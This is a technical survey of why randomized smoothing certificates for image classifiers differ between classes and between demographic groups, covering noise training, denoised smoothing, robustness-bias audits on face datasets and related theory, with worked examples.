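Mohapatra and colleagues apply the ball theorem to images. All valid images lie in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, which fits inside a sphere of radius √d/2, half the cube's diagonal. For that radius and two classes, the sufficient bound gives a noise level of 1/√2, or about 0.71, in any number of dimensions. At that noise level, a class whose region lies within the volume of the training data should have no certificates left.

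The argument is valid, and the exact calculation strengthens its conclusion. A region that fills the whole sphere vanishes at σ = 0.50 rather than 0.71. For CIFAR-10, a region that fills the cube of valid images has a vote share below one half everywhere once σ exceeds about 0.14, because a noisy copy is outside the cube if any one of its 3,072 values is out of range. If the regions of trained networks ended where valid images end, classes could have certificates only at the lowest commonly used noise level, 0.12.

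But networks trained with noise do certify images at those noise levels. At σ = 1.00, a noisy CIFAR-10 image lies about 55 from the original, while half the diagonal of the cube is about 28. Cohen and colleagues still certified 22% of the images correctly at a radius of 1.0. On ImageNet, noise at σ = 1.00 moves an image by about 388, twice the half diagonal of 194, and the smoothed classifier was 44% accurate. The regions of the classes that win these votes must extend far beyond the cube, so the premise of the 0.71 claim is false for them.

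Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) probed the regions of trained networks more directly in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*. They tested a network built for smoothing on 100 ImageNet images, with noise of different lengths. For a substantial portion of the images, the network kept the correct label under nearly all noise up to a length of about σ√d, which is 194 at σ = 0.5. In so many dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to the line from the cube's centre to the image, so noise of that length takes almost any image outside the enclosing sphere. This confirms that the regions reach beyond the training data, but it doesn't show that they go on forever, because a ball-shaped region with a radius slightly larger than the noise length would give the same result.

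Ettedgui and colleagues tested whether the region around an image that shares its class could be a ball centred on the image. They took three CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise in balls of radius 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and compared vote shares at the training radius and at a radius 0.05 larger. If a region contains the whole straight line from the image to each of its points, as a ball centred on the image does, a larger noise radius cannot raise the vote share. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the vote share rose. Regions around those images would have to contain gaps, with more of the same class further out. However, if the true vote shares hardly differed between two such similar radii, sampling error alone would make about half of them appear to rise. The result counts against ball-like regions only to the extent that the changes exceeded this error.

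The regions of networks trained in the ordinary way also look very unlike balls. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on adversarial robustness, notes that the boundary is far from the image in most randomly chosen cross-sections, although an attacker can find a boundary nearby. A nearly flat boundary would produce this pattern. Modeling such a region as a ball overstates how much noise would erode it, because random noise rarely points in the few directions where the boundary is close.

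### Loss of accuracy from crowded training data

A different account starts from the training images instead of the regions. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) models noise training as a vote among the training images, in which closer images have more influence. The paper proves that the vote can reproduce any assignment of labels to the training images below a critical noise level, but only some assignments above it. The proof gives one image a different label from all the others. When the combined influence of the others at that image's location exceeds its own, the vote assigns it their label.

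Their illustration has nine points in the plane, one labelled differently from the rest. With noise spread over a disc of radius 1/8, no point influences another and the classifier labels all nine correctly. When the radius is 2, the odd point gets the label of its neighbours. This resembles the vanishing ball, but with a single training image in place of a region.

For photographs, the critical level seems too high to explain much of the loss. In this model, with Gaussian noise and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, an image keeps its own label if every other image is more than about 4.7σ away. At σ = 0.5 that distance is about 2.3, which corresponds to a typical difference of 4% of the full range in each pixel value. Photographs of different objects are rarely that similar, but noise-trained networks still mislabel about a third of test images at this noise level.

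Real networks may reach their limit sooner than the idealised vote. Gao and colleagues gave training images random labels, which a network can only memorise, and found that adding noise brought training accuracy closer to test accuracy. This supports their view that noise restricts what a network can fit. The theorem implies that images surrounded by images with other labels are the most exposed, but it does not single out any class, because such images could be concentrated in one class or spread over all of them.

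### Which classes lose

The geometric theory has the same difficulty. With more than two classes, knowing that a region is semi-bounded doesn't determine whether smoothing shrinks it. The region loses a point only if another class receives more of the noise added to that point. Suppose three classes divide the plane into wedges that meet at a point, each narrower than 180 degrees, so that all three regions are semi-bounded. If every wedge is 120 degrees, smoothing leaves the borders where they were, by symmetry. With angles of 60, 150 and 150 degrees, the narrow wedge loses its tip to the other two.

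Most image classifiers are piecewise linear networks with finitely many pieces, so from far enough away their class regions look like cones. As σ grows, each class's vote share approaches the fraction of all directions that its cone covers, whatever the starting image. The smoothed classifier therefore eventually predicts the class with the largest fraction for every image. This would fit the near-collapse of the networks trained without noise, although σ = 0.50 may be too small for the limit to apply.

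Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, reproduce the shrinkage in a toy example where the affected class has almost no region left at σ = 4. They call the resulting class gaps a serious fairness issue that needs treatment before randomized smoothing can be fully used in practice. The example supports the claim that compact and narrow regions lose inputs to the classes around them, but it can't show that cats have such a region. Images of cats vary widely, and in Xu and colleagues' model of adversarial training the more spread-out class is at a disadvantage, whereas in the toy example the class with the compact region is. Both claims can be true, because widely scattered images may still fall in a thin decision region, but we can't infer the region's shape from the images.

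Measuring that shape would not give an independent prediction either, because the vote share is already the relevant measure of it: the fraction of the noise around a class's images that falls inside the class's region.

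## What training with Gaussian noise does to the gaps

In the 2020 measurements on CIFAR-10, noise training cut the class gap after smoothing at σ = 0.12 from 100 points to 26. That was still wider than the 18-point gap of an ordinary network without any noise, and the gap of the noise-trained classifiers kept growing as σ increased to 1.00.

Mohapatra and colleagues explain this by two opposite effects on a class with a compact decision region: the vote shrinks the region, and noise training expands it. If all classes have the same number of images, a compact class has more of them close to its border than a spread-out class does, and the noisy copies of these images push the border outwards. At low noise, this expansion offsets part of the shrinkage. At high noise, it can exceed the shrinkage, so that the classifier assigns inputs from other classes to the compact ones.

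They inferred this from class accuracies and did not measure how the borders moved. If expansion came to outweigh shrinkage as σ grew, the worst class at low noise should eventually recover at the expense of others. But cats ranked at or near the bottom at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.00.

### The training loss and the vote

Part of the problem is that noise training minimises a different quantity from the error of the smoothed classifier. For an image x with true label y, let F_y(x + δ) be the probability that the network's softmax output gives to y on a noisy copy. Noise training minimises the average loss over the copies,

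E[−log F_y(x + δ)],

while the loss of the averaged prediction is

−log E[F_y(x + δ)].

The first loss is an upper bound on the second, although Mohapatra and colleagues call it a lower bound. Lowering the first usually helps reduce the second, but the two losses can rank networks differently.

Suppose there are two classes. One network gives the true label a probability of 0.99 on 60% of an image's noisy copies and 0.01 on the other 40%. A second network gives it 0.45 on every copy. The average loss is 1.85 for the first network and 0.80 for the second, so training would favour the second. The loss of the averaged prediction, however, is 0.51 for the first and 0.80 for the second. The true label also wins the vote under the first network, with 60% of the votes, but gets none under the second.

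The average loss is lowest when the network outputs the correct class probabilities for each noisy copy separately. The vote counts only the top label, so a class that is slightly less likely than its rival on most noisy copies of an image can still lose the vote.

### A worked example on a line

Mohapatra and colleagues use a one-dimensional dataset to show how large the resulting gap can be. Suppose half of the data belongs to class A, all at 0, and the rest belongs to class B, with 45% of the data at −1 and 5% at 20. The base classifier is the Bayes classifier, the best possible one for the noisy data, which assigns each value to the class more likely to have produced it.

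On the left, the group at 20 has almost no influence, so the border between B and A lies where the noisy densities of the other two groups are equal:

0.5 exp(−x²/2σ²) = 0.45 exp(−(x + 1)²/2σ²).

The solution is x = −0.5 − σ² ln(0.5/0.45), or about −0.5 − 0.105σ². The border starts halfway between the groups and moves left as the noise grows, passing −1 at σ = 2.18. Smoothing at the same noise level as in training gives these results:

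| | σ = 1 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Region that the base classifier labels A | −0.61 to 10.12 | −1.45 to 10.90 |
| Vote share of A at 0 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Vote share of A at −1 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Vote share of A at 20 | almost 0 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy on class A | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on class B | 100% | 10% |

At σ = 3, every member of B at −1 gets a valid certificate for the wrong label, A, with a radius of 0.45.

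The two classes are equally common, so class imbalance is not the cause. But around 0 and −1, members of A slightly outnumber members of B, because some of B is far away. Heavy noise makes these two groups hard to tell apart, so the Bayes classifier picks the more numerous one. A noisy value of exactly −1 has a 51% probability of coming from A, so the base classifier labels it A. It also labels 56% of the noisy copies of a point at −1 as A, so the smoothed classifier gets all of B's main group wrong.

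Noise training causes the whole gap in this example. A base classifier with borders halfway between neighbouring groups, at −0.5 and 10, would label all three groups correctly after smoothing at σ = 3, with radii of about 0.50 at −1 and at 0. The vote hardly moves an isolated border on a line because the border has no curvature. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the smoothed classifier's loss of expressiveness more to noise training than to the vote.

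### What the two theorems establish

Mohapatra and colleagues prove two theorems about this layout. Let B's main group be at −a and its remote group, with a share ε of all the data, at ka. The example has a = 1, k = 20 and ε = 0.05. Theorem 1, which gives each group some spread, states that A's region grows in proportion to σ² if

k > 1/(2ε) − 1.

For ε = 0.05 the threshold is 9, so the example meets the condition. The condition holds exactly when B's mean lies on the opposite side of A from B's main group. In the example, B's mean is 1.1, so its members at −1 are closer to A's mean than to B's. Tahmassebpur and colleagues found that very wide networks classify heavily corrupted inputs by class averages. A network that does this would mislabel the members at −1 for the same reason.

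Theorem 2 treats the groups as single points and gives the size of the gap, provided that k > e²/ε − 1 and σ is large enough. With ε = 0.05, k must exceed about 147. The example has a much smaller k and still has the gap, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The published theorems contain two errors. The split class is called "class 1" in the dataset for Theorem 1, but the theorem's proof and Theorem 2 use that name for the middle class. Theorem 2 gives the gap as 1 − ε, but it should be 1 − 2ε. Its proof shows that the smoothed classifier mislabels every point at −a, so the split class's correctly classified points make up a share ε of all the data. The class is half of the data, so its accuracy is 2ε. The gap in the example is therefore 90 points, not 95.

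Mohapatra and colleagues scale the line to a length of 1, put the start of the effect at σ ≈ 0.7, and note that researchers use such noise levels for images. This comparison is too loose to predict the effect on photographs, because two CIFAR-10 images can be up to 55 apart. The effect depends on the ratio of σ to the distance between neighbouring groups. With the example's proportions, σ must be about 2.2 times that distance, so at σ = 1.00 the groups would have to lie within 0.46 of each other. Two CIFAR-10 images that close would typically differ by less than 1% of the range in each pixel value. The example shows that noise training can create a gap between balanced classes, but it can't explain the size of the gap on CIFAR-10.

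### When noise training helps

Whether noise training helps can depend on how far apart the parts of a class lie. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, analysed a two-class problem in which the base classifier learns the noisy data perfectly. They proved that if one class occupies ball-shaped regions further apart than the noise reaches, noise training only increases the smoothed classifier's error, because each region shrinks once in training and again in the vote.

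The result can reverse when the regions are close together. Suppose a class occupies two stretches of a line, separated by a narrow gap that belongs to the other class. If the base classifier learned the stretches exactly, then with enough noise the smoothed classifier assigns both to the other class. Training with noise makes the base classifier assign the gap to the first class as well, and the combined stretch is long enough for the smoothed classifier to classify both original stretches correctly. It makes mistakes only in the gap.

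Pal and Sulam then trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at many noise levels between 0 and 1 and smoothed each one at a range of levels. Some noise in training always reduced the overall error. They take this as a sign that real classes consist of closely packed regions, although their theorems do not prove this. The best training noise often differed from the smoothing noise, so the usual practice of setting them equal need not be best.

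Pal and Sulam's theory suggests that, within the same dataset, noise training could help a class in closely packed patches and hurt a class with a remote group, like B in the example. They varied the two noise levels separately, so their experiment could have separated the effect of training from that of the vote for each class, but they measured only the overall error.

### More noisy copies per image

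Standard noise training uses one noisy copy of each image per step, which gives a rough estimate of the average loss. Mohapatra and colleagues used 10, 25 or 50 copies to test whether a better estimate would close the gap. The table gives the smoothed accuracy, in percent, of the worst and best CIFAR-10 classes, with the gap in brackets.

| Noise level | 1 copy | 10 copies | 25 copies | 50 copies |
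|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 67 / 94 (27) | 76 / 96 (20) | 78 / 96 (18) | 68 / 97 (29) |
| σ = 0.25 | 55 / 90 (35) | 68 / 92 (24) | 65 / 93 (28) | 48 / 84 (36) |
| σ = 0.50 | 46 / 84 (38) | 51 / 84 (33) | 52 / 81 (29) | 0 / 87 (87) |
| σ = 1.00 | 22 / 73 (51) | 28 / 74 (46) | 27 / 72 (45) | 3 / 64 (61) |

With 10 or 25 copies, the gap narrows by 5 to 11 points at every noise level, mostly because the worst class improves. These changes are not much larger than the differences between training runs. In the main experiment by Mohapatra and colleagues, worst-class accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.8 points at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50. Still, the gap narrows in all eight comparisons. Even with 25 copies, a gap of 45 points remains at σ = 1.00, so rough estimates of the loss explain only a small part of it.

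The results for 50 copies look like a problem with training rather than a general effect of adding copies. Adding copies makes the gradient estimate more precise but does not change the loss that training minimises. Going from 1 copy to 25 reduces the sampling error from the noise by a factor of 5, and the gap narrows. Going from 25 to 50 reduces the error by only a further factor of 1.4, yet at σ = 0.50 the worst class drops from 52% to zero. The extra precision is unlikely to cause such a large drop.

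One failed run cannot explain the whole column, because the gap widens at all four noise levels. A setting common to the 50-copy runs could have caused the widening, such as a learning rate or batch size unsuited to the larger number of copies. Mohapatra and colleagues instead see a more fundamental problem with this kind of training. They do not report the spread between runs for this table, so repeated runs at σ = 0.50 would be needed to check whether the zero is reproducible.

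### How noise makes classes harder to tell apart

For photographs, the gap more plausibly arises because noise hides the details that separate similar classes. Cohen and colleagues noted that high-resolution images can tolerate more noise before this happens. At a given resolution, some pairs of classes differ over more of the image than others. A ship and a cat differ over large areas, while a cat and a dog may differ mainly around the ears and muzzle.

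Suppose a classifier only has to tell two known images apart. If all 3,072 of their pixel values differ by 0.1, the images are 5.5 apart. If only the values in a patch of 8 by 8 pixels differ by that much, they are 1.4 apart. The best classifier puts a flat border halfway between the two images. At σ = 1.00, the correct label's vote share is then 0.997 for the first pair and 0.76 for the second, and the certified radii are 2.8 and 0.7.

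Both pairs still have perfect smoothed accuracy, because the border is exactly in the middle. A real network has to recognise cats in any pose and position, so it can't rely on comparing a fixed set of pixels, and noise does more damage. If its border is also slightly off-centre, many noisy cat images end up on the dog side. The cat class's certified radius shrinks first, and then its accuracy falls.

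This explanation fits the low accuracy on cats and the higher accuracy on ships and automobiles. It also predicts that cats lose votes mostly to dogs and other animals. Mohapatra and colleagues published no confusion matrix, so their results can't be used to test that prediction. Some training methods from 2025 do act directly on such confusions. The explanation doesn't predict which of two similar classes will lose votes to the other, but the example on the line suggests that a slight local majority in the training data could decide it.

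### Other kinds of augmentation

Noise training is a form of data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of images. Other forms also favour some classes over others. In 2022, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun found that random cropping, which raises average accuracy on ImageNet, could lower accuracy on individual classes by as much as 20 points. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extended this work to methods that combine two training images.

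Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, traced the losses to overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keeps the label "car". The network then learns to label wheels as cars, and accuracy on the "wheel" class falls. In the most affected classes, about 53% of confusions were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 21% were between objects that often appear together. A further 16% were between classes that are practically the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and 10% were between unrelated objects.

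Part of the harm came from ambiguous labels. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one class, so Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the evaluation with annotations that accept any suitable label. For the 50 classes that lost most under the original labels, the average loss fell from 5 points to 1. No class lost more than 11 points with the new annotations. Ambiguous labels could also inflate the class gaps of smoothed classifiers on ImageNet, but they are a less likely explanation on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are distinct.

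To remedy this, Balestriero and colleagues switched off strong cropping for the classes it harmed. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated this, accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes fell from 53.9% to 43.0%. They instead weakened the cropping for up to 50 classes whose labels the network had started giving to images of other classes, such as "car" in the example above. This raised accuracy on the affected classes to 56.3% and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points.

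Kirichenko and colleagues did not test Gaussian noise, but the overlap argument also applies to it, because the noisy copies of any two classes overlap, and overlap more as σ grows. Mohapatra and colleagues recommend fitting noise augmentation to the shape of the data, but with this overlap, training cats with less noise than dogs would probably backfire. A network could learn to treat heavy noise as a sign of a dog, and since every image has heavy noise during certification, it would then mislabel even more cats.

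### Removing the noise before classification

Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids training the classifier on noisy images. It still adds Gaussian noise to copies of the image, but passes each copy through a denoiser before giving it to an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and the classifier together act as the base classifier, so the certificate remains valid.

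*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they are trained on many noise levels. The method picks the step whose noise level matches σ and runs the model once. On ImageNet, this raised the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 57% to 71%, although the classifier was trained on extra data.

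Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, compared denoising with noise training on CIFAR-10 using the same classifier architecture. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0 was 89.5% with the denoiser and 87.0% with noise training. At σ = 1.00, the figures were 48.6% and 42.2%. Even with the denoiser, accuracy fell by about 41 points between the two noise levels. No denoiser can recover detail that the noisy image no longer contains, and Jeong and Shin point out that higher noise always reduces the information an image carries about its label.

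A denoiser fills in missing detail from its training data, and it may restore an image as the wrong class. Carlini and colleagues observed this at high noise and suspect it is why their method did worse than the best noise-trained classifiers at large radii. Running the diffusion model through all its steps, with fresh noise at each one, gave sharper images that often showed something other than the original. A single step gave blurrier images that were more faithful to the original.

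In the example on the line, denoising produces exactly the same error as noise training. The denoiser that minimizes squared error returns the average of the original values that could have produced a noisy value, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an ordinary classifier with borders at −0.5 and 10 labels the result. The denoised value falls below −0.5 only if the original is more likely to have been −1 than 0. The same condition applies to the noise-trained classifier, so the left border is again at −1.45 when σ = 3, and accuracy on B is again 10%.

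Jeong and Shin distinguish two kinds of failure. With the diffusion denoiser at σ = 1.00, no label had more than half of the votes on 43.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so these images get no certificate. A wrong label had more than half on another 7.6%, which can therefore get a certificate for the wrong class. They suggest that the denoiser may associate certain backgrounds with a particular class, which would produce the second kind of failure.

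To help the first group, the method starts at the highest noise level and moves to a lower one whenever no label wins a majority. This reduced the first figure to 5.0% but raised the second to 14.5%. Images that reach a lower noise level have a smaller maximum certified radius. If these images come mainly from easily confused classes, the method would replace part of the accuracy gap with a gap in certified radius.

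Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, adapt the classifier to the denoiser instead. Denoising can make a picture of a cat look like a dog, and training on every denoised image would teach the classifier to call such pictures "cat". They therefore train only on denoised images that the classifier assigns to the original class. If no denoised version of an image qualifies, they keep the one that looks most like the original class. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 29.5% to 39.4%.

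These three studies report certified accuracy averaged over all classes, so their results do not show whether denoising narrows the class gap. The filter used by Jang and colleagues could widen it. If a classifier mistakes denoised cats for dogs more often than the reverse, the filter removes more cats than dogs from the classifier's training, including some that the denoiser restored correctly.

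## Gaps between groups of people, 2021

The gaps described so far are between the classes a network predicts. Robustness can also differ between groups of people that the network doesn't predict. For example, a network that estimates age from photographs of faces can be more robust for men than for women, or for one racial group than for another. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) looked for such gaps in *Fairness Through Robustness*, using both attacks and smoothing certificates. They presented the work at a conference on fairness in March 2021 and believed they were the first to show that groups can differ in robustness.

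### Equal accuracy, unequal distance

In their definition, a classifier has robustness bias if members of one group lie significantly closer to or farther from a decision boundary than everyone else. Accuracy does not reveal this bias. In their illustration, two classifiers both label every point correctly, but a perturbation of a given size can change the first classifier's answer for 70% of the round points and only 30% of the crosses. The same perturbation can change the second classifier's answer for 30% of each.

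To measure the bias, they draw a curve for each group P. Its height at distance τ is

I_P(τ) = (correctly labelled members of P farther than τ from the boundary) / (all members of P).

The curve starts at the group's accuracy and falls as τ grows. If the distance is a certified radius, the curve shows the group's certified accuracy. The area under it, A_P, is the group's mean distance to the boundary with errors counted as zero. The score compares this area with the average area for the other groups:

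relative robustness gap = (A_P − A_rest) / A_rest.

A gap of −0.2 means the group's mean distance is 20% shorter than that of the others. Nanda and colleagues write this score as σ(P), which is unrelated to the noise level σ. Their published formula also sums the other groups' curves where it should average them. With ten identical classes, the sum would give every class a gap of −0.89 instead of zero.

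The score depends on accuracy as well as on robustness bias as defined. Suppose the correctly labelled members of two groups are equally far from the boundary, at an average distance of 0.5, but accuracy is 80% in one group and 60% in the other. The areas are 0.40 and 0.30, so the second group has a gap of −0.25 even though there is no robustness bias. This matters for the face datasets because the networks' accuracy was only 66% to 71% on UTKFace and 46% to 51% on Adience.

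When certificates are used as the distances, the area equals the group's average certified radius. It therefore has the same weakness that Sun and colleagues found in that average. A group with many wrong labels can appear more robust than a group with none.

### Attacks and certificates as measures of distance

Nobody can compute the exact distance from an image to the boundary of a deep network, so Nanda and colleagues estimated it in two ways. The first uses two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which search for small L2 changes that give the image a different label. The boundary can be no farther away than the altered image, so the resulting distances are upper bounds. If an attack searches less well on one group, that group looks more robust than it is.

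The other substitute is the certified radius from randomized smoothing, which Nanda and colleagues describe as a lower bound on the distance. It is a lower bound for the smoothed classifier, whose boundary differs from the original network's. Suppose the original network misclassifies inputs in a tiny region right next to an image. An attack may find that region, but hardly any noisy copies of the image land in it, so the certified radius can be much larger than the true distance in the original network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing changes the model and warn against giving too much weight to comparisons between the two methods.

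### Results on photographs of faces

The audit covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), the same images sorted into 20 broader classes, and two face datasets. UTKFace has labels for age, race and gender, and Adience for age and gender. The networks had to predict one of five age groups on UTKFace and one of eight on Adience. Nanda and colleagues tested five standard architectures (AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and SqueezeNet) on every dataset, plus some smaller or more specialised networks.

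According to smoothing certificates, every fully trained model on UTKFace was less robust for people labelled "black" and people aged 40 to 60 than for the others, and more robust for people labelled "asian" and those aged 0 to 15. Both attacks showed the same pattern. For ages 15 to 25 and over 60, the result varied with the model. Even when a gap had the same direction across models, its size often varied widely.

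The race gaps may be partly due to age. The model predicts age, and some age groups are farther from the decision boundary than others. If children made up more of the images labelled "asian" than of the rest, that group would look more robust even if race made no difference within each age group. Nanda and colleagues scored race and age separately, so their scores cannot distinguish the two effects.

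Gender gaps were smaller. In a logistic regression model, where distances can be computed exactly, UTKFace showed a bias for the label "black" but not for "female", and Adience showed only a minor bias for "female". Whether a dataset looks fair can therefore depend on which attribute is used to divide it.

Nanda and colleagues also argue that pre-training introduces some of the bias. The five standard networks were pre-trained on ImageNet and showed gaps after a single pass through UTKFace. A network trained from scratch showed almost none at that point, but its predictions were still close to random, so it had hardly any correct predictions to compare across groups. By the end of training it was biased in the same direction as the others for the four groups above, so pre-training is not necessary for those gaps. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), a review, lists biased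 pre-training as one of several explanations in later work, along with differences in feature distribution between groups and differences in difficulty between classes.

These results are limited because they depend on how the datasets label people. Nanda and colleagues call the race and gender categories reductive, and consider predicting age from a face a flawed task with many ethical concerns. They used the datasets only to show that robustness can differ between groups.

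### What the certificates can show

Nanda and colleagues checked their substitutes against the exact distances from the logistic model. The five datasets had 151 groups in total, counting each class and each value of a sensitive attribute. Each attack agreed with the exact calculation in 125 cases (83%) on whether the group was more or less robust than the others. Smoothing agreed in 101 cases (66.9%).

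Two unrelated measures can agree on more than half of the groups by chance, so 101 agreements out of 151 are weaker evidence than they would be if each were a coin toss, which would make that many very unlikely. A few classes far from the boundary can raise the average and leave most of the others below it, and Nanda and colleagues did find such outliers. If 70% of the groups had negative gaps on each of two unrelated measures, the measures would agree 58% of the time. The check also provides little evidence about people, because 130 of the 151 groups are CIFAR classes and at most eight concern race or gender.

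The errors in the size of the gap are more worrying than the sign count. The exact gaps and the smoothing gaps differed by 0.08 on average, less than the 0.17 and 0.19 for the attacks. But the differences for smoothing had a variance of 0.19, or a standard deviation of 0.44, against about 0.25 for the attacks, so a group with a true gap of −0.2 could easily appear to have a positive one.

Some of this disagreement is expected even without any error, because a certificate depends on all the nearby boundaries, while the exact distance depends only on the closest one. The median exact distance on UTKFace was 0.12. With σ = 0.125 and one flat boundary at that distance, the vote share is 0.83 and the certified radius is also 0.12. A second boundary at the same distance, perpendicular to the first, lowers the vote share to 0.69 and halves the radius to 0.06. With four such boundaries, the vote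 share is 0.48 and the image gets no certificate, although the exact distance is still 0.12. A group whose images lie where several age groups meet would therefore do worse under smoothing than under an exact measurement.

This could also explain why agreement between smoothing and attacks on the deep networks was lowest on the dataset with the most classes:

| Dataset | Labels | Smoothing and DeepFool agree on sign | Smoothing and Carlini–Wagner agree on sign |
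|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | 8 age groups | 83% | 80% |
| UTKFace | 5 age groups | 74% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 classes | 75% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100, broader classes | 20 classes | 66% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 classes | 54% | 54% |

The results of the two attacks agreed in 94% of comparisons, but both attacks search for the same thing in the same network, so this agreement does not make either a better indicator of certificates.

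The check matters less to someone who wants to know how well a smoothed classifier protects each group, because the certified radius is then the quantity of interest, not a substitute for a distance in another model. For this purpose, the UTKFace results show directly that average certified radii differ between groups of people. They do not show how much certified accuracy differs at any particular radius, because the average combines all radii and counts errors as zero.

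The gaps may also not carry over to smoothing as people normally use it. Nanda and colleagues report no noise level, but the example command for CIFAR-10 in their released code uses σ = 0.125, which limits the certified radius to about 0.48. They describe ordinary training and mention no added noise, and their conference slides list the effect of using robust models as an open question. Without noise training, smoothing can make a network give most images the same few labels, as it did on CIFAR-10 at almost the same noise level. If "0–15" were one of those labels, young children would appear very robust. The attacks showed bias in the same direction in the unsmoothed networks, so this effect is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could have distorted the size of the gaps.

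### Penalising the gap during training

Nanda and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the difference between images inside and outside the group in the share that are correctly labelled and farther than a chosen distance τ from the boundary. They estimated each image's distance from the boundary by treating the network as linear around the image and dividing its output by the length of its gradient.

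They tested the penalty on three networks for CIFAR-10 and three for UTKFace divided by race. The groups' curves moved closer together, but the slides describe the result as "More equal, but less robust". This can happen because the penalty applies only to the difference between groups, which shrinks whether the better-protected group moves towards the boundary or the other group moves away from it. The penalty also acts on the original network's distances, so it does not directly control the vote shares that determine certificates.

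Making accuracy more equal can also reduce robustness. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) compared a UTKFace classifier trained in the ordinary way with one trained to satisfy a fairness requirement, and found the fair one much less robust to the same amount of perturbation. A smoothed classifier with equal accuracy across groups could likewise have smaller certified radii for all of them.

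### How equal noise can harm groups unequally

Smoothing adds the same amount of noise to everyone's photograph. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved that equal noise can produce unequal errors across groups, even with unlimited data and the same true relationship in every group. Their proof is for linear regression, which predicts a number rather than a class.

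Suppose the number to predict, y, equals a person's true feature z, but the model's input is z plus random noise. The best straight line through the noisy data is flatter than the true one, because an extreme reading is likely to be partly noise. This pulls predictions towards the overall average, which matters little for people near the average but makes predictions systematically too low for people far above it and too high for people far below it.

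In one of Khani and Liang's examples, the noise has a variance of 1. (Their text once calls the second group the larger one, but their line fits only if the first group is twice as large.) The fitted line is 8/11 times the noisy reading plus 6/11, which gives these results:

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the true feature | 1 | 4 |
| Variance of the true feature | 0.5 | 1 |
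| Average prediction | 1.27 | 3.45 |
| Mean squared error, one noisy reading | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Mean squared error, averaged over many noisy copies | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Without noise, both errors would be zero. With it, the model overestimates the larger group by 0.27 on average and underestimates the smaller one by 0.55. For a single feature with true slope β, the difference between the groups' average errors is

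|β| × V_u / (V_z + V_u) × |difference between the group means|,

where V_u is the variance of the noise and V_z the variance of the true feature over the whole population. The difference in squared error also depends on the groups' variances and sizes.

The last row of the table imitates smoothing by averaging predictions over many noisy copies of the same person's true feature. This removes the random error but leaves the pull towards the average, which came from training. Both groups' errors fall by the same amount, so the ratio of the smaller group's error to the larger group's rises from 1.4 to 3.3. Taking more noisy copies at certification therefore does not correct a bias that the model learned from noisy training data.

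Giving the model each person's group removes the difference in average error, but in the example, two people with the same noisy reading would then get predictions 1.8 apart if they belonged to different groups.

Khani and Liang also added equal noise to three real datasets, on crime rates in US communities, law students' grades and secondary school students' grades. When the model was not given the group, the difference in average error grew wherever the groups' means differed, but not between male and female law students, whose features had similar means. The difference in squared error grew between racial groups in the crime data and in the law student data, where 86% of students were white, but not between the sexes in either student dataset.

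Khani and Liang's regression setting differs from smoothed face classification in two important ways. A classifier can lean towards the average and still choose the right label. The noise in their setting also permanently hides information from the model, whereas smoothing starts from a clean image. Their result applies most naturally to noise training, where the network learns from noisy faces. If faces from a small group differ from the average in ways that matter for the label, the network may treat part of that difference as noise. Testing this would require certified radii by group at several levels of training noise, which Nanda and colleagues did not measure.

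### Certificates against biased training data

Group gaps also appear in a very different kind of certificate. In *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) asked whether a prediction would stay the same if some of the training data were wrong, rather than if the input changed. A decision tree sorts people by yes-or-no questions. Their method follows the tree's training on all possible versions of the data at once, and a person gets a certificate if every version gives them the same label.

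They applied this to COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, using a decision tree with a single split. In one test, they assumed that some Black people with a positive label might have received it wrongly, for example because of heavier policing. When up to 1.1% of the training labels (about 51 people) could be wrong in this way, the method certified 32.9% of White test samples and 0% of Black ones. Both rates stayed the same as the share of labels that could be wrong rose to at least 10.8%.

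The result depends heavily on that assumption. When Meyer and colleagues instead assumed that some White people had wrongly received negative labels, the gap nearly vanished and Black men became the most robust group. They are also unsure whether the 32.9-point gap comes from the data or from their method, which can fail to certify a robust prediction.

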